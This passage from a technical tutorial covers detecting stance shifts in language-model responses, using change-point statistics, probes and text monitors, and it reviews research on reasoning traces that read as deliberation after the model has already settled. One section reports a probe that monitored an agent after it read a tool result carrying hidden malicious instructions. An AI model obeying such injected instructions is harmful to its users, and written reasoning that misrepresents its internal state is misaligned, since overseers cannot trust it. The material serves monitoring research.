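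Chiu also found that 79% of the variation in correct ideas was between time periods, and concluded that the method had identified distinct periods effectively. But the method chose the breakpoints to make the periods differ, which accounts for part of the 79%. Shuffling the turns within each group and repeating the search would show how large the percentage gets by chance.

### How certain the position is

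Penalized segmentation gives one answer without saying how close the alternatives came. A Bayesian method gives a probability for each position.

Suppose the readings before the shift come from a normal distribution f₀ with mean 0.9, and those after it from f₁ with mean 0.3, both with standard deviation 0.2. The *log-likelihood ratio* measures how strongly one reading favours the second distribution:

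Z = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) = 15(0.6 − x)

Z is positive for readings below 0.6. The evidence that the new phase began at a given sentence is the sum of Z from that sentence to the end. If sentences 2 to 6 are equally likely starting points before the readings are considered, the probability afterward that the phase began at each one is proportional to e raised to that sentence's sum.

| Sentence | Reading | Z | Sum of Z to the end | Probability that the new phase starts here |
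|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | −4.80 | | |
| 2 | 0.88 | −4.20 | 13.50 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −1.50 | 17.70 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 3.75 | 19.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 7.20 | 15.45 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 8.25 | 8.25 | below 0.001 |

Sentence 4 is again the best candidate, but sentence 3, where the hedging starts, has a probability of 18%.

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the factor for one change against none is the average of e raised to each of the five sums, or about 54 million. Six readings don't justify that much confidence. The factor is so large because this model allows only two explanations, a constant level of 0.9 or a drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

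In their Forking Paths work, Bigelow and colleagues used a more flexible model in which the number of changes is unknown and each segment has its own level and slope. A program draws thousands of random combinations of these quantities in proportion to their probability. The share of draws with a change at token t estimates the probability of a change there, and the share with no changes estimates the probability that nothing happened. They accepted that a response contained a change if

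P(at least one change) / P(no change) > 9

which means a probability above 90%. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is one only if both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. If the model started with equal probabilities for zero, one, two and so on up to nine changes, the ratio would be 9 before it had seen any data. Analysts should therefore report the prior along with the ratio.

Bigelow and colleagues reduced the outcome distribution at each token to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. If a response starts at 50% Sydney and 50% Canberra, certainty about either city is equally far from that starting point, so the series would stay flat if the language model switched directly from one certainty to the other. Anyone who reuses this change-point model for stance can avoid this problem by using the probability of one named answer instead.

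The software also rescales each series, so tiny fluctuations in a nearly flat one can look like changes. To address these false positives, Bigelow and colleagues adjusted the noise setting by hand and added random noise with a variance of 0.03 (a standard deviation of 0.17). The added noise could also hide small real shifts. Running the method on responses that keep one stance throughout would show whether the adjustments prevented false positives.

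### Raising an alarm while the model writes

The standard online method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page published in 1954. It uses the same Z. After sentence n, the evidence for a shift that began at sentence k is Z_k + … + Z_n. The monitor doesn't know k, so it takes the largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative. Each new sentence adds the same Z to every sum, so the monitor only has to keep the largest one:

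S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + Z_i), with S_0 = 0

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. On the six readings, S is 0, 0, 0, 3.75, 10.95 and 19.2, so with h = 5 the alarm comes at sentence 5. The estimated onset is sentence 4, the first sentence after S was last zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point. A monitor should record both positions, since the alarm comes at or after the estimated onset.

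Adding up the evidence makes little difference here, because sentence 5 has a Z of 7.2 and would have crossed the threshold by itself. It matters more for small changes. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the mean of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, which is invisible in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it causes a false alarm at reading 112.

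If the readings are independent and the two distributions are correct, the average number of sentences before a false alarm is at least e^h, or about 148 for h = 5. The true average in this example is several times longer. For large thresholds, the average delay after a real shift is about h / D, where D is the average value of Z after the shift, also known as the KL divergence between the two distributions. Here D is 4.5, so the delay is 5 / 4.5, or roughly 1.1 sentences.

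Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile, since going from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but increases the minimum average run before a false alarm from 148 sentences to about 22,000. Lorden showed in 1971 that, for long runs, no other method can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay for the same run length. His worst case assumes the least favorable onset and the least favorable readings before it. Pollak later proposed a milder measure that averages over those readings, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes.

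An average run of 148 sentences may be too short if the responses are long. Suppose each response has 100 sentences and the monitor should raise a false alarm in only 1% of responses without a shift. The average run then has to be about 10,000 sentences, so h should be ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. In the example, S reaches 10.95 at sentence 5, so this stricter threshold wouldn't delay the alarm.

The guarantee is also sensitive to wrong assumptions about the readings. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives a more general approximation for large thresholds:

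average run ≈ e^(ωh), where ω > 0 solves E₀[e^(ωZ)] = 1

E₀ is the average over readings before the shift, and ω is 1 if the assumed distributions are right. If the readings before the shift have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.2, ω falls to 0.44. The formula then gives a run of only about 9 sentences for h = 5.

*E-detectors* (2022) proves a minimum average time before a false alarm for a whole class of possible pre-change distributions, so the analyst doesn't have to pick exactly the right one. However, the method is usually slower to detect a real change.

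### How fast an alarm can be in practice

Itkin tested online detection on hallucinations, which, like stance changes, begin at a particular token of a response. The data were 2,700 responses in which people had marked the hallucinated spans, and each token had 33 features, such as the probability the model assigned to it. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum detection delay was about 1.3 tokens.

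Real detectors were much slower. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed features took 41 tokens to detect an onset. A recurrent network, which can learn its own way of accumulating evidence, took 11 to 13 tokens for the onsets it caught, but it missed more than two-thirds of them. Including the missed onsets raised its delay to 56 to 66 tokens. The average hallucinated span was about 11 tokens long, so many alarms probably came after the span had ended.

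Itkin also compared classifiers that score each token separately. A linear one took 31 tokens and a nonlinear one took 18, so most of the network's advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring individual tokens better, and about a quarter came from accumulating the scores. For stance shifts, this suggests improving the probe before trying a more elaborate alarm rule. Stance phases that last several sentences should also be easier to catch than 11-token spans.

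### When a reasoning trace becomes certain

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) applied CUSUM to reasoning traces in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, presented at ICML. They made the model answer every 128 tokens and measured the answer's entropy, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of every token. They divided each trace into an Uncertainty Region, with high entropy and varying answers, and a Confidence Region, with low entropy and stable answers. Across three models, the change between regions came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones.

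Xu and colleagues describe the change as abrupt, partly because their average curve drops steeply. But they lined up the traces at their sharpest drop before averaging, which creates a step in the average even if no single trace has one. Suppose a series falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 readings, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The real decline is 0.01 per reading, but the largest single drop will typically be around 0.35. If many such series are lined up at that drop, their average will show a drop of the same size. If neighbouring readings also have similar noise, the average will stay high for a while before the drop and low for a while after it, much like two regions.

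A fairer test would force each answer twice, using a different phrase each time, to produce two sets of readings. The analyst could find the sharpest drop in one set and average the other set around that position. A drop caused by noise in the first set would mostly disappear from that average.

Xu and colleagues also plot six individual traces, which fall sharply, but their breakdown shows that a single clean change isn't the norm. On a mathematics benchmark, 63% of one model's traces had at least one reading that favoured uncertainty after the first one that favoured confidence. A single stray reading is enough to put a trace in that 63%, so the two regions may still be a fair description of many of these traces.

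The practical aim was to stop reasoning once the model had settled. Across three models and three benchmarks, stopping at the CUSUM alarm gave an average accuracy of 63.06%, compared with 64.3% for the full traces. The reported token saving was 11.1%, but the published token counts imply about 10%. Two existing methods saved about as many tokens but were less accurate, at 59.78% and 58.70%.

These alarms are deliberately set to come after the change, so they don't locate it precisely. Xu and colleagues used 100 validation traces to choose thresholds of 35, 125 and 65 for the three models. With these thresholds, the delay formula gives an alarm 40 to 95 readings after the change, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. They wanted a safety margin because accuracy kept improving for about 20 readings after the change. An analyst can find the onset in such a trace by looking at where S last left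 zero.

Entropy also can't distinguish one confident answer from another, so a monitor that checks it only every 128 tokens could miss a reversal entirely.

### When readings depend on each other

The formulas assume that readings within a phase are independent. But neighbouring sentences share a topic and much of their wording, and an attention probe also reuses earlier tokens. An unusually low reading is therefore often followed by another, and CUSUM adds them up as if each were independent evidence.

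If the correlation between readings is ρ for neighbours and fades geometrically with distance, the threshold has to be about (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) times as high as for independent readings to keep false alarms equally rare. That is three times as high for ρ = 0.5 and 19 times as high for ρ = 0.9. Correlation may partly explain why Xu and colleagues needed such high thresholds.

One way to handle correlation between successive readings is to subtract the part of each reading that is predictable from the previous one, and analyse x_i − ρx_{i−1} instead of x_i. The analyst should estimate ρ from responses that keep one stance, since a shift makes any series look correlated. Chiu's model accounted for the correlation by including the previous turn, and Chiu then tested the remaining errors for correlation in all 20 groups.

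Another remedy is to ignore the formula and count false alarms on real responses, as *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) does for a monitor that detects when a model gets stuck in a loop. The monitor's scores depend on earlier text and its running total resets at zero, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

### When the stance drifts

All the methods applied to the Sydney readings so far assume a sudden step, and all put the shift at sentence 4. But a straight line that falls by 0.20 per sentence fits the six readings better than a step does, with a fitting error of 0.034 instead of 0.077. A line that stays flat for two sentences and then falls steadily fits slightly better still, at 0.022, and its first lower reading is at sentence 3, where the hedging begins. Six readings are too few to choose between these descriptions, but they show that the estimated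 onset can depend on the shape the analyst assumes.

For finished responses, a gradual shift can be identified by fitting a model that allows each segment a slope, as Bigelow and colleagues do, and comparing it with a model of level segments. If the sloped model fits clearly better, it makes sense to report where the shift starts and ends instead of a single change point. This would suit traces like those in the hint experiment, where the share of hinted answers rose over many sentences. An online monitor can report the stretch from the estimated start of the shift to the alarm.

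### When a phase is short

A short phase may end before enough evidence has built up. With the distributions assumed above, the first sentence of a new phase adds 4.5 to S on average, just under the threshold of 5. If the phase lasts only one sentence, the monitor detects it about 43% of the time.

Li and colleagues give a condition under which their offline method reliably finds every change:

(size of the jump)² × (length of the shortest phase) ≥ c σ² ln(N / δ)

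Here N is the number of units, δ is the acceptable probability of failure and c is a constant. If the jump is half as large, the shortest detectable phase is four times as long. For a series made by resampling, doubling the number of continuations at each point halves σ², so phases half as long become detectable. To look for shorter phases with a probe, the analyst can take readings at every token instead of every sentence, although these will be more strongly correlated and add less information than the same number of independent readings.

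### When the old stance briefly returns

A response can also change its answer and soon change it back, which binary segmentation handles particularly badly. Suppose a probe reads 0.9 for ten sentences, 0.1 for three and 0.9 for another ten. Two changes would reduce the cost by 1.67, but the best single split reduces it by only 0.19, because the readings on both sides of any split are mostly 0.9. The usual penalty is 0.25 here, so binary segmentation stops without finding either change.

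A search over all divisions finds both changes. Li and colleagues instead use the *narrowest-over-threshold* method, which tests many random stretches of the series. Among those with strong enough evidence of a change, it picks the shortest, which is likely to contain only one change. It then repeats the search on either side.

CUSUM can place the onset too late when the old stance returns before the alarm. If sentence 5 of the Sydney response had scored 0.88, S would have fallen from 3.75 to zero, and the estimated onset would have moved to sentence 6. The same behavior is useful for deciding when to stop a trace. Among the 63% of traces that went back and forth, stopping at the CUSUM alarm lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for stopping at the first highly confident answer.

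An analyst can record the earlier switch by running an offline method on the whole series once the response is complete. To detect a return to the old stance after the alarm, the monitor can start a second CUSUM that adds −Z at each sentence, so that readings typical of the old stance count as evidence of a change.

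## Whether the text and the activations shift together

An analyst can locate a stance change by coding the sentences of a response and by running a probe over it, but the two results may differ. In the Sydney response, the text reverses at sentence 5, but the probe's output drops most at sentence 4. Comparing the results shows whether the model's disposition changes when it writes "wait, no", and whether a change in disposition shows up in the text at all.

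### Four combinations

Over any short stretch of a response, the text and the activations can shift together, separately or not at all. The examples below are variations on the Sydney response.

| Case | Example | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shift | "No, it's Canberra", and the probe moves to Canberra | The text reflects a real change of disposition | The probe is only picking up the new words |
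| Text only | "Wait, is that right? Yes, Sydney", and the probe stays at 0.9 | The "wait" is a habit or a routine check | The model became less confident without changing its answer |
| Activations only | The probe moves to Canberra three sentences before the text gives any sign of doubt | The text omits the change or delays it | The probe moved for another reason, such as a new topic |
| Neither | The text and the probe both stay with Sydney | The stance didn't change | Both methods missed the change |

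A shift that appears only in the text is easy to misjudge, because stance includes how confident the model is in its answer. A model can become less sure that Sydney is right and still be almost certain to answer Sydney, perhaps because it has no other candidate. A probe for the answer would stay level, so the analyst also needs to measure confidence before concluding that a "wait" in the text reflects no change in stance.

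### Three readings of the same trace

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026) compares text and activations in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each step of a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer using their attention probe, a forced answer, and a text monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace up to that step and named the answer the model seemed to be heading toward, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't clearly indicate one. The researchers instructed it not to solve the question itself.

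On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, the probe and the forced answers were usually right from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, at least for DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement over a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller gap between the two benchmarks.

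Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. Some of the measured gap between the probe and the monitor probably arises because the monitor was instructed to favor "N/A" over an early guess. A classifier trained on the same partial traces as the probe would be a fairer comparison.

### Inflection points in confident traces

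The researchers also had the monitor label each step, usually a paragraph, as a backtrack ("No, that's wrong"), a realization ("I see now"), a reconsideration ("Let me reconsider") or none of these. They then picked out the MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout, which were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The table gives the number of inflection points per step.

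| | DeepSeek-R1, confident | DeepSeek-R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were therefore about twice as common in the less confident traces. This is much weaker than the claim in Goodfire's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The published rates, including DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step, imply that traces in which the probe stayed confident throughout contained roughly 28% of the steps and 15% of the inflection points. The remaining inflection points did not all come from traces with large shifts, since a trace in which the probe rises from 85% to 95% also counts as less confident.

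Question difficulty could explain part of the twofold difference. A hard question lowers the probe's confidence and gives the model more to check. To rule this out, an analyst could, for each question, sample many traces and compare the high-confidence ones with the rest.

### Which comes first

A match between whole traces doesn't show that the text and the activations shift at the same point. In the Python example from the first section, they did. To test this more generally, Goodfire defined a probe shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probe's top probability between consecutive steps. It then tested whether an inflection point was more likely in the ten steps after a probe shift than in other ten-step windows, and whether a probe shift was more likely after an inflection point.

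The results changed with the model and the dataset:

- For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a probe shift. This wasn't so on GPQA, and inflection points hardly predicted later probe shifts on either dataset.
- For GPT-OSS, the main text reports that inflection points tended to come before probe shifts on both datasets. However, the appendix reports that on MMLU, 59% of windows after a probe shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of other windows. On GPQA the trend went the other way.

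The results also changed with the settings. The effect for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU was strongest with a threshold of 50 points, and the effect for GPT-OSS appeared mainly with a window of one step. Goodfire concludes that no simple local relationship holds across responses, datasets and models.

The design of the test makes unstable results likely. GPT-OSS wrote an average of 0.064 reconsiderations per step, so about half of all ten-step windows would contain at least one even if reconsiderations occurred at random.

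The test also pools windows from different traces. Confident traces supply many windows without a probe shift and hardly any with one, and they also contain fewer inflection points. This could produce much of the twofold difference on MMLU even if the inflection points fell at random within each trace.

The definition of a probe shift can also miss reversals. If the probe goes from 70% Sydney to 65% Canberra, its top probability changes by only five points. An attention probe's slow response to new tokens could also make the text seem to shift before the activations.

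### A lag profile with a permutation baseline

A sharper test would measure the probe's movement separately at each distance from an inflection point. If p_t(a) is the probe's probability for answer a at step t, the amount of probability that moves between answers at that step is

d_t = ½ Σ_a |p_t(a) − p_{t−1}(a)|

The *lag profile* is then

A(k) = the average of d_{t+k} over all inflection points t

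A peak at a negative k means that the probe tends to move before the text does. For the reversal at sentence 5 of the Sydney response, the profile is 0.18 at k = −2, 0.35 at −1, 0.23 at 0 and 0.07 at +1, so it peaks one sentence before the reversal. This assumes that Canberra gets all the remaining probability.

The analyst also needs to know what profile to expect if the timing is unrelated. This is difficult when both series drift over a response, because any two drifting series can appear related. In a satirical demonstration described in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

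One possible baseline is the wrap-around shift used to check decoded hidden states, but it doesn't correct for drift. In simulations with slowly drifting signals, *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* found false positive rates of up to 100% for this and several other methods. A method that requires several recordings under the same conditions did better.

Such recordings are easy to obtain from language models. The analyst can sample many responses to one prompt, then pair the inflection points of one response with the probe readings of another. This preserves the question's difficulty and the usual drift over a response, but breaks any link in timing between the text and the activations within a single response. Since the responses differ in length, the analyst must match steps by number or by relative position.

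After repeating the swap many times across many prompts, the analyst compares the highest point of the real profile with the highest point of each swapped one:

p = (1 + number of swaps with a peak at least as high) / (1 + number of swaps)

Using the highest point over all lags corrects for having tested several lags. *Lag‐sensitive cross‐correlation analysis of mother–infant HF‐HRV synchrony during free interaction* calculates its p-values in a similar way, with 100 shuffled versions of each pair's heart-rate data, so the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The result should be reported with the choice of baseline, because some baselines are more conservative than others, as *Identification of movement synchrony* notes.

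In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) plot something close to a lag profile for Qwen3-8B. They used conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule from feedback of +1 or −1. They subtracted the model's average activations before it satisfied the rule from its average activations afterward to get a direction meant to track whether the current approach is working. On competition mathematics problems, the score along this direction dropped sharply just before backtracking phrases such as "Wait". They aligned the traces at the phrase, not the drop, so averaging couldn't have created the drop. Swapping traces would show whether a drop of that size is unusual at that stage of a response.

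### Commitment in nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations at every step for nine open models on seven benchmarks. They read the activations with the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the correct answer once it contained it.

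These two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on MMLU-Pro.

The average is hard to interpret without a chance level. Two unrelated signals that were each on for half of the steps would agree 50% of the time. Both signals also track the correct answer rather than the model's current answer, so a model that moved from one wrong answer to another could show 100% agreement. The text signal never switches off, so a trace that names Canberra and then rejects it still counts as having reached Canberra. The average therefore describes when the correct answer first appears rather than when the model reverses its stance.

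Li, Yang and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest type, at 58.0%, covers steps where the internal signal hardly changes. They interpret these steps as text written after the model has settled on its answer. A signal that stays near zero also hardly changes, so the classification alone doesn't establish that the model had settled.

Their experiments give better support. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting traces at such steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at random ones. This second result is less clear, because if these steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves the model more reasoning to use.

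### Directions that cause backtracking

Steering can show whether an internal change produces the written one, which timing alone can't. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a small DeepSeek-R1 distillation and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in 300 traces, then calculated a difference-of-means direction from the layer-10 activations roughly 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. Steering with this direction made the reasoning model write words such as "wait" much more often.

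They also calculated a direction from the base model's activations on the same traces. It was similar to the first direction (cosine similarity 0.74) and induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and reasoning training apparently taught the model to act on it. The internal signal can therefore be present without the written behaviour.

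The direction doesn't simply promote the word "wait", since it has no strong component towards that word's output. It also isn't a good detector of backtracking, because it is active through much of a trace and backtracks occur without it. Ward and colleagues investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. Their main measure counted backtracking words, not changes of answer, so many of the induced backtracks could have left the answer unchanged.

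Confidence seems to be involved in backtracking. Jiang and colleagues found that steering towards low value made backtracking more common and steering towards high value made it rarer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) had three 32-billion-parameter models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each sentence that proposed an answer, then calculated the direction in the activations from low to high ratings. Subtracting this direction at a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points.

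Cheng and colleagues also built a direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well as the first direction but had far less effect on stated confidence. This suggests that low confidence leads to backtracking, and that the second direction acts later, closer to the choice of words. They caution that steering can show what effects a direction has but doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on it.

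### When only the text changes

Most written backtracks don't change the answer. In the traces Cheng and colleagues collected, the models proposed an answer about eight times on average, but around 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. A word such as "Wait" or "But" came directly after at least half of the proposals before the final one. Judged by whether the answer changes, these are mostly text-only shifts. The steering results suggest that some nevertheless reflect low confidence, which would make them changes in firmness or signs of continuing doubt.

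*First Try Matters* (2025) reports the same pattern across eight models. Most reflections reaffirmed an answer the model had already given. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, which is more consistent with reflecting out of habit than out of doubt.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, 2025) measured whether each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer, and recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because some steps might matter only when the others are unreliable. The score is the average size of the two effects.

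On mathematics problems, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, the trace contained a correct self-check, but after the researchers changed the earlier numbers, the model did not use the check and answered wrongly. However, the score relies on forced answers, so it misses any effect a check has through the reasoning that follows it.

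### When only the activations change

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes can detect when a model is computing from corrupted input, even though the model's stated confidence does not reflect the problem. The paper stresses that detecting this state is different from predicting what the model will do, so an internal sign of an error does not necessarily mean the answer will shift.

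A model can also fully reverse its answer without putting the change into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studied models that reason in internal vectors and found a lasting reversal in 32% of the answers it tracked. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so these look like corrections of a superficial first guess. But the models had no written reasoning where a reversal could have appeared, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary model leaves one out of its written reasoning.

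Li, Yang and colleagues classed 5.2% of their mismatches as silent error correction, in which the text and the internal signal disagree for a while and then agree again. This pattern would also appear if the text were just slow to state the answer. To check a suspected silent shift, an analyst can resample the response from just before and just after the probe's reading changes.

### Whether written shifts improve the answer

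If a written change of course reflected insight, responses that contain one should be more accurate. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models that they trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged that the model shifted from one strategy to another in 6.31% of the traces. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in those without.

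This pooled comparison exaggerates the difference. About 83% of the smallest model's shifted traces came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that it almost never solved with or without a shift. The separate results are more informative:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
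| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature reduced the smallest model's mathematics gap from 18 points to 8, so harder problems probably account for much of the original gap. The crossword advantage fell to 3 points, which could be chance. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found no reliable benefit in DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, although they give DeepSeek-R1's shift rate as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

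Even the 8-point gap doesn't show that shifts do harm. A model is more likely to abandon a strategy that is failing, so the shift may be a symptom of the failure. An experimenter could isolate the shift's effect by sampling many continuations from the point just before it and comparing those that change course with those that don't.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead triggered reconsideration from outside. After a first attempt, they queried the model again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers corrected and 23,500 spoiled. The model had a second attempt as well as a new instruction, so this doesn't measure the value of a spontaneous shift.

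The detector relied on written cues, so it couldn't distinguish a change in the model's disposition from a change in wording alone. These two kinds of shift could have opposite effects on accuracy. To test this, researchers could run a probe on the shifted traces, group the traces by whether the probe's output changed at the same point as the text, and compare accuracy between the groups.

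## Scoring detectors and choosing between them

A probe, a change-point method and a hidden Markov model may each place the shift in a response at a different sentence. An analyst can choose between them by comparing their onsets with those that annotators marked. The test also needs responses without a shift, because a detector that reports a shift in every response will never miss a real one.

### Setting the threshold

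The analyst should choose the alarm threshold on separate responses, before running the test. A simple choice is the highest score in a set of responses without a shift. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number of independent responses this takes:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For α = δ = 0.05, n is 59. If the true rate were above 5%, all 59 responses would stay below the threshold less than 5% of the time. Lowering α to 0.01 raises n to 299. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so it is safer to count prompts than responses.

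A good AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Gao used a probe to monitor an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after the agent had read a tool result containing hidden malicious instructions. The probe predicted whether each of ten attempts at a task would carry out those instructions, with an AUC of 0.92. Yet at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt carried them out. AUC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor uses only one, usually a high one. Two thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms also gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which suggests that the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

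False alarms add up when a detector has many chances to raise one. At a rate of 5% per attempt, ten independent attempts produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The hallucination detectors that Itkin compared averaged one false alarm per 100 tokens, on responses about 120 tokens long. If the alarms fell at random, about 70% of the responses without a hallucination would contain at least one. The real share would be lower if a few responses produced most of the alarms. For a monitor that interrupts responses, the false alarm rate per response is the one to report.

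Even a low false-alarm rate per response can be too high if shifts are rare. If 5% of responses contain a shift, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 5% of the other responses, about half of its alarms will be false.

### Matching alarms to onsets

Annotators rarely agree on the exact token or sentence, so a test normally allows a margin of M units on either side of the labelled onset. An alarm inside the margin is a hit, and each onset can have only one hit. *Precision* is the number of hits divided by the number of alarms, and *recall* is the number of hits divided by the number of onsets. F1 combines them:

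F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector raises three alarms on a response with two shifts and catches both shifts, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. Truong and colleagues note that M must be smaller than the distance between neighbouring onsets. In the Sydney response, the hedging starts at sentence 3 and the reversal at sentence 5, so M can be at most 1.

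The annotators' disagreement is a sensible guide to M. If the onsets they mark are usually within two sentences of each other, a detector can't reasonably be expected to do better. Requiring an exact match can make a detector look worse than it is. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of three small models to label hallucinated tokens. The classifiers' F1 was 0.22 to 0.35 for the first token of a hallucination and 0.46 to 0.80 for later tokens. Under this scoring, an alarm one token late counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so near misses may explain part of the gap.

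van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, extend the calculation to several annotators. Precision accepts an alarm that matches anyone's onset, while recall is an average over the annotators. They applied these scores to 37 real series, such as oil prices, each with labels from five people. With default settings, none of the 13 methods did significantly better on the single-variable series than a baseline that never reports a change. The baseline's average F1 was 0.645, and the best method's was 0.698.

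The baseline does so well partly because of a scoring convention. To avoid dividing by zero, van den Burg and Williams count the start of every series as a change that every method finds. A method that reports nothing therefore gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 on a series with one real change. Most responses probably contain one stance shift or none, so this convention would inflate the score of a detector that reports nothing. It is better to drop the convention and score responses without a shift by their false alarms.

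Using the same margin on both sides also means scoring an early alarm like a late one. *CHASM* (2026), which tests an online change-point method, sets the two margins separately. It counts an alarm before the window as false, an alarm after it as late, and no alarm as a miss. Recording these outcomes separately is useful for detecting stance changes because an alarm two sentences early could prevent a harmful reversal, while one two sentences late could not.

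For phases, van den Burg and Williams use a *covering* score. Each labelled phase is matched with the detected phase that overlaps it most, and the overlap is the number of units in both phases divided by the number in either. The score is the average overlap, weighted by the length of the labelled phases. Suppose the annotator starts a new phase at sentence 5 of the six-sentence response and the detector starts it at sentence 4. The overlaps are 3/4 for the first phase and 2/3 for the second, so the score is (4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.67) / 6 ≈ 0.72.

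Detection delay is informative only alongside recall. In Itkin's test, the quickest detector caught only 24% of the onsets, while a slower one caught 40%. The first may seem quicker because it missed the onsets that take longer to detect. To correct for this, Itkin counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response. Another option is to compare two detectors only on the onsets that both caught.

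### Equal scores, different timing

In this invented example, four of the eight responses contain a shift, and each response has 20 sentences. The table gives the sentence at which each of two detectors first raises an alarm.

| Response | Labelled onset | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
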